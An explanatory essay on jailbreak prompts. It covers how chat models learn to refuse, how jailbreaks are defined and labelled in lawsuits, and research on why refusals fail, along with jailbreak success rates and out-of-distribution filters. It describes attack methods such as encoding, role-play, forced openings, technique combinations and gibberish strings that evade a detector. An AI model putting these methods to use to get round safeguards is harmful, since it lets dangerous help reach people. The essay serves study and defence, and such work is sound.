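# Are jailbreak prompts out-of-distribution inputs, foreseeable misuse or product malfunction?

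## What is a jailbreak prompt, and what depends on how it is classified?

A jailbreak prompt is a request to an AI chat model, written so that the model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. Users have shared such prompts on social media since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Some ask the model to play a character without scruples. Others encode the question, translate it into a less common language, or set rules for the answer that make it hard to refuse.

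People disagree about what to call a successful jailbreak. Engineers often say that the prompt was "out-of-distribution", meaning roughly that it was unlike the examples the model learned from. In court, developers call it misuse, while the people suing them say that the product was defective or malfunctioned. The choice of word has begun to matter because developers are now being sued. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, discuss eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, though these cover much more than bypassed safeguards.

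### How a chat model comes to refuse

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a chat model, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has learned grammar, chemistry, programming and a good deal about fraud and poisons, because all of that was in the text. It is not yet an assistant, and may well follow a question with five more questions instead of an answer.

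Instruction training turns the base model into a chat model that answers prompts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology outlines the steps OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025). People write a fairly small set of ideal answers, and the base model learns to imitate them. People then compare alternative answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Further training uses these predictions as scores and pushes the chat model towards answers that score well.

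Safety training uses much the same methods, but the developer includes harmful requests and rewards the model for declining them or steering the user elsewhere. The model generates a refusal as it does any other reply, a fragment at a time, and safety training makes the opening words of a refusal likely after certain kinds of request. This training does not reliably erase what the model learned in pretraining, and NIST describes attackers who try to recover or re-enable those capabilities. If the knowledge were gone, rewording a refused question could hardly produce the answer.

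The developer then builds a system around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. These parts can include filters, which are separate programs that read the user's prompt or the model's reply and block what looks harmful. The company may also monitor accounts and ban users. Developers layer these safeguards so that one can fail without letting harm through. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update between its yearly editions, described the aim as protection against both "misuse and malfunction". A prompt can therefore get past the model's trained refusal and still fail because a filter blocks the answer before it reaches the user.

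### A definition, and where it strains

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early systematic study of why jailbreak prompts work, gives the most useful definition. It starts with a prompt P that asks for a "restricted behavior", something the developer trained the model to avoid. In the paper's mild example, P asks which tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. A jailbreak attack submits a modified prompt, P′, to try to get an on-topic answer to P. The attacker can use only the chat window, and can't see the model's internals or change the instructions the developer places before the conversation.

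They sorted the results into three classes: the model refuses P′, it gives an on-topic answer to P, or the outcome is unclear, as when a question about bombs gets advice on bath bombs. They judged each reply by whether it answers the *original* question. A more recent survey, *SoK* (2026), puts the same idea in symbols. The attacker applies some transformation T to the harmful prompt, so that P′ = T(P), and the attack succeeds if Judge(M(P′), P) = true, where M(P′) is the model's reply. The reply is judged against P rather than P′ because the rewording may have hidden what the user wanted.

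The definition also requires that the model would have refused P. Wei and colleagues checked this by sending their 32 main test prompts unaltered. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered one of them (3 percent), and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none. Their second set of 317 prompts included only those that neither model would answer when asked plainly. Without such a check, nobody can tell whether a model answered because the prompt was clever or because the safeguard was weak. The same is true of a single incident that ends up in court, so it is useful to have a record of how the model responded to the plain question before anyone argues about the rewording.

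The definition has two limitations. First, a jailbreak can count as successful even if the answer is poor, so the number of successful jailbreaks does not measure harm. Wei and colleagues did not score accuracy, though they remark that the answers often looked informative. Second, the definition compares one prompt with another, but users can also get harmful output by breaking a request into small steps, and NIST describes attacks that open with seemingly benign messages and work up to the real request over many turns. No single message in such a conversation has to be P′, so it makes more sense to compare the plain request with the whole conversation.

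Whether a prompt counts as a jailbreak can depend on the user's intent. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs" and classifies it under the goal of "misuse enablement". *Jailbroken*, by Wei and colleagues, also describes attacks, but its scoring uses only the input and output text. Suppose a worried parent gets a refusal, rephrases the question without trying to get around the restriction, and receives the forbidden answer. This would be an ordinary safeguard failure under the scoring in *Jailbroken*, but not a jailbreak under NIST's definition. Because NIST's definition makes misuse part of the word's meaning, anyone who adopts it cannot then use the word "jailbreak" as evidence that the user misused the product.

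### What a jailbreak is not

If a user asks for something harmful in plain words and the model answers, there is no jailbreak, because the user bypassed nothing. The user may still have behaved just as badly. GPT-4's one answer in the control test was of this kind. In such cases, the developer loses the most attractive fact in its defence, that the user worked to get around the safeguards.

Prompt injection is a separate problem that is often confused with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024), the programmer who named it, has complained. According to his definitions, which appear in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted text to the developer's trusted instructions, while jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model. In the more troubling, indirect form of prompt injection, a user asks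 an assistant to summarise a web page in which somebody has hidden instructions, perhaps to pass on the user's private messages. NIST points out that a third party mounts this attack and that the user is often the victim. It would make little sense to blame the user for misuse in such a case. The two problems overlap somewhat, since NIST also describes jailbreaks delivered inside an injected document.

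Someone with enough access can also retrain a model until it stops refusing, which NIST calls "fine-tuning circumvention". This is easiest where the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because the developer cannot recall them. Once the retraining has worked, the user needs no special wording. Retraining alters the product, unlike a jailbreak prompt, which works on the product as the developer supplied it.

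### Who is involved, and the vocabulary of liability

The developer trains the model, the deployer builds it into a service, and the user types the prompts. One company often fills the first two roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. But different companies can fill them, as when a shop runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model, and blame can then be divided between them. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, describes a May 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had talked at length with a chatbot. The judge decided only that the complaint was sufficient for claims to proceed against the company behind the app and against Google, as the alleged maker of a component.

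The injured person may be the user or someone who never used the product. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his family is suing OpenAI. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT drew up a plan for a woman in North Carolina to murder her husband. A user's misconduct may count against their own claim. A husband in such a case is not at fault for the user's misconduct, so it can only shift blame from the company to the user, who may be unable to pay.

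In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) explains, state law mostly governs the liability of those who make and sell products. A few terms recur in the disputes:

- **Negligence** is carelessness that causes harm. A court considers whether the defendant owed a duty of care to a foreseeable plaintiff, whether the defendant breached it, and whether damage followed, in the summary given by Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*.
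- **Strict product liability** attaches to a defective product. How much care the manufacturer took to prevent the defect does not matter, as the textbook chapter *Product Liability* puts it. The defect may lie in the manufacture of one item, in the design, or in the instructions and warnings.
- **Causation** is the link between the conduct or the defect and the injury. The plaintiff has to show that the harm would not have happened otherwise, or at least that the defendant contributed substantially to it, and that the connection is not too remote.
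- **Comparative fault** divides responsibility. A court cuts an injured person's damages by that person's own share of the blame, and in many states a share of around half or more ends the claim.

Strict liability does not make a company liable for every injury involving its product. The plaintiff must still prove causation and damage, and Open Casebook, a collection of tort law teaching materials, notes that products can injure people even when they work exactly as they should. It is also uncertain whether a chatbot counts as a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that courts have typically treated software as a service, although the *Garcia* judge accepted that the app could be a product for at least some purposes.

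### Three labels for one event

"Out-of-distribution" describes an input. Wei and colleagues use it for encoded questions, which they think safety training probably never covered. In a dispute, the term suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which makes it hard to blame on anyone's carelessness. OpenAI has made a similar argument in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned, though nothing in that account involves a jailbreak. But whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the makeup of some body of data, and that alone does not determine whether a competent developer should have expected the input.

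"Misuse" describes what a person did, and it is a recognised defence in product cases, as is the argument that the injured person knowingly accepted the risk (Rolf, 2024, *Product liability cases*). OpenAI relies on it in the Raine case. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company's lawyers say that Raine broke the terms of use and repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past warnings, and that the model directed him to sources of support more than 100 times. OpenAI also denies causation, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. Its filing lists "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" as possible causes, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. These are different claims, since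 a use can break every rule in the contract and still be predictable, which is why Rinkerman counts a possible duty to identify likely misuse among the core open issues.

"Malfunction" describes how the product performed compared with what its maker intended or what people may legitimately expect of it. The Raine family argues along these lines that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. The label shifts attention to the choices the company made before release. It does not prove a legal defect, since a safeguard can sometimes fail even when the design is reasonable.

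"Out-of-distribution" describes an input, "misuse" describes a person's conduct, and "malfunction" describes a product's performance, so each label can apply without the others. Someone who asks for a bread recipe in Morse code, and gets one, has sent a very unusual prompt, but there is no misuse or malfunction. If a would-be arsonist asks for help in plain English and the model refuses, the user has attempted misuse and the product has worked as intended. If the arsonist asks the same question in Morse code and the model answers, all three labels apply, because the input was unusual, the user meant harm, and the safeguard failed.

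So a company's proof of misuse and a plaintiff's proof that the safeguards failed do not refute each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts "malicious use" and "malfunctions" under separate headings, which is reasonable for a survey of risks, but an answer obtained by a jailbreak prompt can belong under both. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties want the makers and the users of advanced models to be liable, in civil and criminal law, when someone misuses the models.

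## Why does safety training cover less ground than a model's capabilities?

A developer can broaden pretraining by adding more text, without deciding what the model should learn from each page. Safety training takes more work per example. Someone has to think of a harmful request, or a kind of harmful request, and the developer has to decide what a good response looks like. There are therefore far fewer examples, and most resemble things people ordinarily type. As a result, a large model can follow requests in many forms that its safety training didn't cover.

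In 2023, Wei and colleagues gave the name "mismatched generalization" to the failure of safety training to cover everything a model can do. They also described a second failure, "competing objectives", which can happen even when the whole prompt is in plain English. A later explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. These explanations overlap but don't account for exactly the same failures.

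### Mismatched generalization

Generalization is how a model handles inputs that were not in its training examples. If a developer trains a model to refuse a few hundred questions about making weapons, it will usually refuse a new one too, because the new question resembles the old ones. Problems arise when the model's ability to answer generalizes to more inputs than its tendency to refuse.

Encoded text is the standard illustration. Computers have common schemes for rewriting ordinary text as strings of letters and digits, which programs can exchange easily and people can hardly read. The failure then goes roughly like this:

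1. The text collected for pretraining contains many such strings, and a large enough model learns to turn them back into words.
2. What the model learned in instruction training carries over to encoded requests, even if the developer's examples were all in natural language.
3. The examples in safety training probably include no encoded requests.
4. A user sends a harmful request in encoded form. The model can decode it and tends to answer requests, but its training has not made a refusal likely for this sort of input.

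A weaker model might be safer here because it could not read the request. A strong model would probably refuse the same request in ordinary English. It fails on inputs that it can handle but that its safety training examples did not cover.

Outsiders can check the first two steps by sending the model harmless encoded requests. They have to infer the third because the companies do not publish their safety data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they had only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses.

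### Competing objectives

A chat model's training rewards it for continuing text in a likely way, for following instructions, and for refusing harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but a jailbreak prompt can bring them into conflict by adding an instruction that is harmless in itself and hard to follow while refusing, such as a demand for a particular tone or style.

Wei and colleagues think this works in two stages. First, the model follows the added instruction because its training penalised it for refusing harmless ones. Once the reply has begun cooperatively, a refusal would be unlikely to come next in the kind of text the model saw in pretraining, so the model goes on to answer.

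Every word of such a prompt can be ordinary, and the developer may have trained the model on the same question many times. The model still has a tendency to refuse, but something else outweighs it. This explains why role-play prompts and restrictive rules for the answer can work on a familiar question, and why small changes to the added instruction can matter so much. That sensitivity to small changes would be puzzling if the only problem were that the prompt was unfamiliar.

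### The 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all released in March or April 2023. They curated a set of 32 harmful prompts meant to be difficult to exploit, because OpenAI and Anthropic had used such examples to guide their safety training. Half the set was every harmful example in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and they adapted the other half from Anthropic's red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. GPT-4 wrote a larger set of 317 prompts, which the researchers did not look at until they had collected the data, so they could not tune their attacks to them.

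They ran 30 methods on each model, including the control, and sorted all 2,970 replies by hand into the three classes described earlier. They then tested the three most successful methods on the larger set, using only GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

The best method, which combined several simple techniques, got an on-topic answer from GPT-4 on 94 percent of the curated prompts. The best result on Claude v1.3 was 84 percent. For each model, at least one method worked on every one of the 32 curated prompts. On the larger set, at least one method worked on 96 percent of prompts for GPT-4 and 99 percent for Claude. Counting any single success favors the attacker, but a real attacker can also try one method after another.

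The ablations, in which the researchers changed one ingredient of an attack and ran it again, are more informative about causes. Telling GPT-4 to open its reply with a cooperative phrase worked on 22 percent of the curated prompts, but replacing the phrase with a neutral greeting cut this to 6 percent. Rules forbidding the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25 percent, but on none when the researchers reversed the rules. Both versions of each attack were about equally long and odd, so the content of the instructions must have made the difference, as competing objectives would suggest. The evidence from Claude is weaker. The rules worked on 16 percent of prompts and the reversed rules on none, but the cooperative opening never worked.

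The results for encoded text fit the four steps above less neatly. When the researchers encoded the question and asked for an encoded reply, GPT-4 answered 34 percent of the curated prompts and Claude 38 percent. When they encoded only the question, the figures fell to 9 percent and zero. If an unfamiliar question were enough to get past safety training, encoding the reply should not have mattered so much. Wei and colleagues suggest that what the model has already written helps determine whether it refuses, which would mean that an encoded reply removes another cue. These numbers are small, though, since 9 percent of the 32 curated prompts is only three.

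Claude v1.3 refused every role-play prompt, probably because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. It refused even a harmless request under the same role-play framing. The training did not protect it against the other jailbreak techniques, at least one of which worked on every curated prompt.

### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Wei and colleagues could not look inside GPT-4 or Claude. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) could measure what safety training had changed because it used Llama-2 and Gemma, small models for which Meta and Google had published both the base and safety-trained versions.

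A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers attached a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests and compared the probabilities that the two versions of a model gave to the next token at every point in the answer. The versions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. More than 96 percent of the safety-trained models' replies to the harmful requests began with one of a few stock refusal phrases.

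The probability of a harmful answer can be split in two:

P(answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

Suppose that safety training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The product is 0.0009, so the model looks very safe in an ordinary test. But if something gets the opening into place, the chance of the rest is still 0.9. (The numbers are made up, but Qi and colleagues use the same decomposition.)

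Llama-2's base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of test requests. When researchers started its replies with a short refusal, the figure dropped to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the phrase. When they gave the safety-trained version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42 percent of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57 percent.

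The usual training methods make this shortcut easy to learn. People who write example answers for training don't begin a harmful reply and then break off to refuse. When a developer scores the model's own replies instead, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal will hardly ever produce a harmful opening, so the developer rarely has a chance to penalise what would follow.

Qi and colleagues then trained Llama-2 on 256 unnatural examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal. After this, supplying five harmful tokens worked in only 2.8 percent of cases, while the model's usefulness on ordinary tasks fell only slightly. Automatically generated text, added to the end of a request to force a cooperative opening, had worked on 36.5 percent of the 330 requests before this training and worked on 18.4 percent after it. That is a large improvement, but the remaining successes suggest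 that shallow training was only part of the problem.

The shallow-safety account helps explain why a cooperative opening leads to a full answer, the second stage of competing objectives, and why retraining can undo refusals so quickly. Six small updates on harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and they changed the opening tokens most. The account may also explain why an encoded reply helped in the 2023 experiments, since a refusal would not open in its usual form. It does not explain why a model fails to start refusing when it reads an encoded question, and mismatched generalization is still the better explanation for that.

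*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity still indicates whether a reply is harmful well into the reply, if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and take their reading there. The signal even becomes clearer as the reply goes on. So the model may carry a usable signal of harm and still not refuse. The training method affects how far into a reply safety training reaches. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, on average across three models.

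The weakness also persists in commercial models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model resisted misuse better than the previous version did, but slightly less well when someone else wrote the start of its reply.

### Would a more capable model be safer?

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone, meaning more data and larger models, would not be enough to prevent jailbreaks. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, so making the model larger does not remove them. The method behind InstructGPT, which they say OpenAI used as the basis for GPT-4, penalizes a model for drifting too far from the base model, so safety has to trade off against pretraining even during safety training.

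Mismatched generalization could get worse with scale, because a larger model can do more things that safety training has to cover. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not follow encoded requests, and 91 percent of its replies to them were unclear. GPT-4, the larger model, could follow them and answered about a third of the harmful ones. But the most effective role-play prompt worked less often on GPT-4, succeeding on 75 percent of the curated set, compared with 97 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

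Later evidence supports the modest version of the argument, that capability alone does not make a model safe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found a very weak relationship (R² = 0.097), with differences in capability accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the institute's red team, notes that more capable models were slightly harder to attack. The comparison therefore gives no sign that greater capability generally makes models easier to attack.

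Wei and colleagues called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their main example is a filter that runs on a weaker model. If the main model can read and write an encoding that the filter cannot, a harmful conversation in that encoding can get past the filter. The UK AI Security Institute raised the same concern two years later.

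Parity between the filter and the main model is a sensible aim, but it doesn't specify how capable the filter must be. The filter needs to recognise harm in any form the main model can express, but it doesn't need to match the model at physics or poetry. A developer could also block whatever the filter cannot read, although this would inconvenience programmers, who handle encoded text for ordinary reasons.

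### A 2026 test of the limits of generalization

In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested whether a model that resists individual jailbreak techniques also resists combinations of them. The researchers, who work at a security company, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model with published weights. They wrote ten harmful prompts in each of seven categories, such as fraud and malware, and used both automatic and human judgments of whether each reply was harmful.

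One technique alone had a success rate of 14.3 percent, and a combination of three had 71.4 percent. These percentages are less precise than they look, because the study's breakdown lists them as one and five categories out of seven and doesn't give separate results for the 70 prompts. One pair of techniques did as well as all three, so adding more did not always help.

Shida and colleagues see this as evidence for mismatched generalization. They think the model had learned to deal with each technique separately, and that there are too many combinations for training to cover. That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, since they did not know which combinations OpenAI had used in training. They also suggest a different explanation, that the combined prompts overload the model's reasoning about safety. Some of the techniques resemble what the paper lists under competing objectives.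 The result does show that testing techniques one at a time can make a model look safer than it is.

### How hard is it to jailbreak a current system?

Since 2023, the best-protected systems have become much harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute tested two systems, released six months apart, for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biology. An expert needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the first system using an attack that was already public, but more than seven hours and a new attack to jailbreak the second. The institute had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by then. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's red team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

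Progress is uneven, seemingly because companies have put more effort into some areas than others. Davies says that jailbreaking one model took around five hours for biological misuse and around 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A company's safeguards can therefore cover one subject well and others badly, just as safety training can cover requests in ordinary English but miss encoded ones.

The broadest recent comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts on each of four leading models, using requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They called a jailbreak universal if it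 worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one of these areas.

Researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 random combinations and 385 expert ones were universal jailbreaks, compared with 18 and 231 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The tests left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which are often stronger, so Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still be vulnerable.

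0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, reported in June 2026 that 130 of them had worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though it had to cut the Fable 5 test short. Timm and colleagues, however, found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8. The results most likely differ because they looked only for jailbreaks that worked reliably in a few heavily guarded areas. In a statement that 0DIN quotes, Anthropic said it suspects that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but said that its filters would keep blocking some harmless requests to allow a wider safety margin.

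These results measure whole systems, and much of the improvement comes from safeguards outside the model. Anthropic runs separate classifiers, a kind of filter, alongside Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share an underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. A low jailbreak success rate against Fable therefore does not measure how well the model's own refusals generalize.

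Filters can also be narrow. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99 percent of cases. That is a good repair, but the figure is for a technique Anthropic already knew about.

### Does "mismatched generalization" predict failures or only name them?

This explanation can be circular. A prompt gets past a model's refusals, somebody concludes that safety training did not generalize to it, and then offers that conclusion as the reason the prompt worked. Researchers often use the term only to sort attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), for example, divides known attacks into the two types from 2023 before proposing a detector. Sorting attacks this way helps organise the field but does not test the theory.

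The sorting can also be wrong, because someone who sees only the final answer can't tell which safeguard failed. Timm and colleagues point out that changing the form of a text might work because the model has had less safety training on that form, or because the new form gets past a separate filter.

The idea makes some testable predictions. If the failure occurs only when a model can handle the input, a model that cannot read an encoding should not give useful answers to harmful requests written in it. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved this way. Wei and colleagues also used the idea to design new attacks, several of which worked.

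But others mostly failed. In one test, the researchers replaced letters with similar-looking digits. GPT-4 still refused 84 percent of the curated prompts, and Claude refused all of them. The models could presumably read the unusual spelling, since they recognized the prompts as something to refuse. Safety training had either covered this kind of text or generalized to it. So a model's ability to read a strange-looking prompt is not enough to predict that the prompt will jailbreak it.

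A proper test requires control over the safety training, so that researchers can train a model to refuse some kinds of jailbreak prompt, leave out others, and measure whether the refusals carry over. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment of this type. Training on three categories did not protect the model across the others, and it became more vulnerable to most of them. Mismatched generalization predicts the lack of protection but not the increased vulnerability. The paper suggests that abrupt refusals conflict with the model's pretrained tendency to continue a text coherently, an explanation much closer to competing objectives.

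The same kind of test could show whether a remedy broadens safety training. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, meaning that the model's response changes although the harmful intent does not. It uses 100 pairs of prompts to train a model to give a reworded request the same refusal as the plain one, then tests the model on 100 new prompts in the same format. Success on such a test would show that the refusals extend to new questions. Testing whether they extend to new kinds of rewording would require leaving some kinds out of training.

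For now, mismatched generalization is a fairly good guide to where a model is likely to be weak, which is on forms of input that it handles well but that its safety training did not include. The developer knows what that training included and outsiders mostly do not, so the developer is much better placed to use the idea before something goes wrong. Even the developer could not use it to predict which particular prompt will succeed.

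## Are jailbreak prompts out-of-distribution, and relative to what?

A developer trains a chat model on several datasets, the filters around the model have their own training data, and none of these exactly matches what users type. A prompt can be unusual in one of these distributions but common in another, so calling it "out-of-distribution" means little without naming the distribution.

### The definition

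Start with a reference distribution P, which assigns a probability to every possible prompt. A prompt x is out-of-distribution relative to P if

P(x) < τ

where τ is a cut-off. Someone has to choose both P and τ, and a different choice of either can change the verdict on the same prompt.

Raw probability is a poor measure of how unusual a text is, because every extra token makes a passage less probable. If each token has a probability of about 1 in 20 given the words before it, a passage of 10 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻¹³ and a passage of 100 tokens about 10⁻¹³⁰, although the longer one is no more unusual. Engineers therefore often use perplexity, which averages over the tokens and is about 20 for both passages. A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose perplexity is too high, such as strings of random characters.

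Even with that correction, an unusual input can be more probable than a typical one. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and you toss it 1,000 times. The most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads in a row, yet you would be surprised to see it, because nearly every run has around 900 heads. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with complex data, where a model can assign a high probability to an input quite unlike its training examples. Its method instead checks whether a prompt falls in the region where ordinary prompts normally fall. It turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of known prompts. Many other detectors also replace P(x) with a measure of distance, but they still need a reference and a cut-off.

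Whether a prompt counts as out-of-distribution also depends on how finely one compares. Most prompts longer than a few words are new as exact strings, so requiring an exact match would make nearly all of them out-of-distribution. A useful comparison has to be based on broader features, such as topic, language or format, and a prompt can be familiar in topic but new in format.

### Four things a prompt can be unusual relative to

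The broadest reference is the pretraining text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, writes it as a weighted mixture of sources:

P_pre = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + α_M P_M

Each P is one source, such as program code or news, and each α is its share of the whole. The more sources a developer adds, the less remains outside the distribution. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) says that training on text from across the web has made the boundary "blurry". *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) starts with a toy case because the boundary is so hard to draw. It takes a model trained only on simple stories with no spelling mistakes and gives it stories with typos, which the researchers could be confident it had never seen, though nobody can be that sure with a commercial model.

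The safety-training examples are a much smaller reference.

A filter has its own training data, which may come from a different company than the model's. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's LlamaGuard, a filter trained largely on harmful requests in plain English. LlamaGuard caught 72 percent of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts. It caught 50 percent of the same prompts when they were wrapped in a template, 20 percent when they were embedded in program code and 12 percent when they were written in encoded text.

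Finally, jailbreak prompts can be compared with the prompts that users actually send. The best public record of these is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which collected about a million conversations from two free chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models. The users wrote in at least 68 languages, and only 53 percent of the exchanges were in English. In a sample of English conversations, 61.9 percent opened with a request for help with creative or other writing. WildChat is an imperfect stand-in for ChatGPT's traffic because its users needed no account, and *JailbreakHunter* (2024) notes that people typically attempt jailbreaks more often on anonymous public platforms than on commercial ones.

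This last reference also depends on the service. Two of the AdaptiveGuard researchers work for Transurban, a toll-road operator whose chatbot answers questions about invoices and accounts. A request for a sonnet would be unusual there but routine on ChatGPT.

Mismatched generalization requires two of these references at once. Wei and colleagues describe the inputs as out-of-distribution for the safety-training data but within the scope of the pretraining text. In symbols:

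P_pre(x) ≥ τ₁ and P_safety(x) < τ₂

Both conditions have to hold, so calling a prompt out-of-distribution without saying relative to what gives only half of the explanation. It also doesn't explain jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives, because those don't need an unusual prompt.

Wei and colleagues list a request for the answer in a structured data format as one case of mismatched generalization. Programmers often ask for such formats. If the researchers are right that safety training had not covered them, the prompt was outside the safety training but normal for users.

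### Four kinds of jailbreak compared

The table gives rough judgments for four broad kinds of jailbreak. Developers publish little about their safety data or filters, so the middle two columns are partly guesswork.

| Kind of prompt | Pretraining text | Safety-training examples | A filter's training data | Users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | Inside, for common encodings | Probably outside in 2023, less certain now | Often outside | Rare |
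| Machine-optimised string | Outside | Outside, unless the developer added some | Varies | Very rare |
| Role-play in ordinary prose | Inside | Often inside | Often inside | Common |
| Long conversation | Each message inside | Uncertain | Outside, if the filter learned from single messages | Uncommon |

Encoded text is the standard example of an out-of-distribution jailbreak, and experts still use it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of the jailbreaks used ciphers. Less expert attackers may do worse with encoded text. In a red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of any type of technique, at 9.4 percent.

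An attacker makes a machine-optimised string by running a program that tries many small changes to a text and keeps those that make the model more likely to comply. The result often looks like gibberish. These strings are the strongest case for calling jailbreaks out-of-distribution, but even here the choice of reference matters a great deal. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested a perplexity filter on four fairly small open models, with the cut-off set to flag about 5 percent of harmless prompts. On three of the models, the filter caught every prompt in one family that used such strings, and on the fourth it caught a quarter of them. Across twelve families of jailbreak, most written in more natural language, it caught only 12 to 25 percent on average.

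They also tested MTK, the detector proposed in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, which examines a model's internal activity instead of the text. On Llama-3, it caught 0.2 percent of the family that the perplexity filter had caught completely. The researchers then attached gibberish strings of this type to 850 different harmful requests. MTK caught 96.9 percent of the requests without the strings but only 0.7 percent with them. The strings that made a prompt unusual by perplexity therefore made it look ordinary by MTK's measure.

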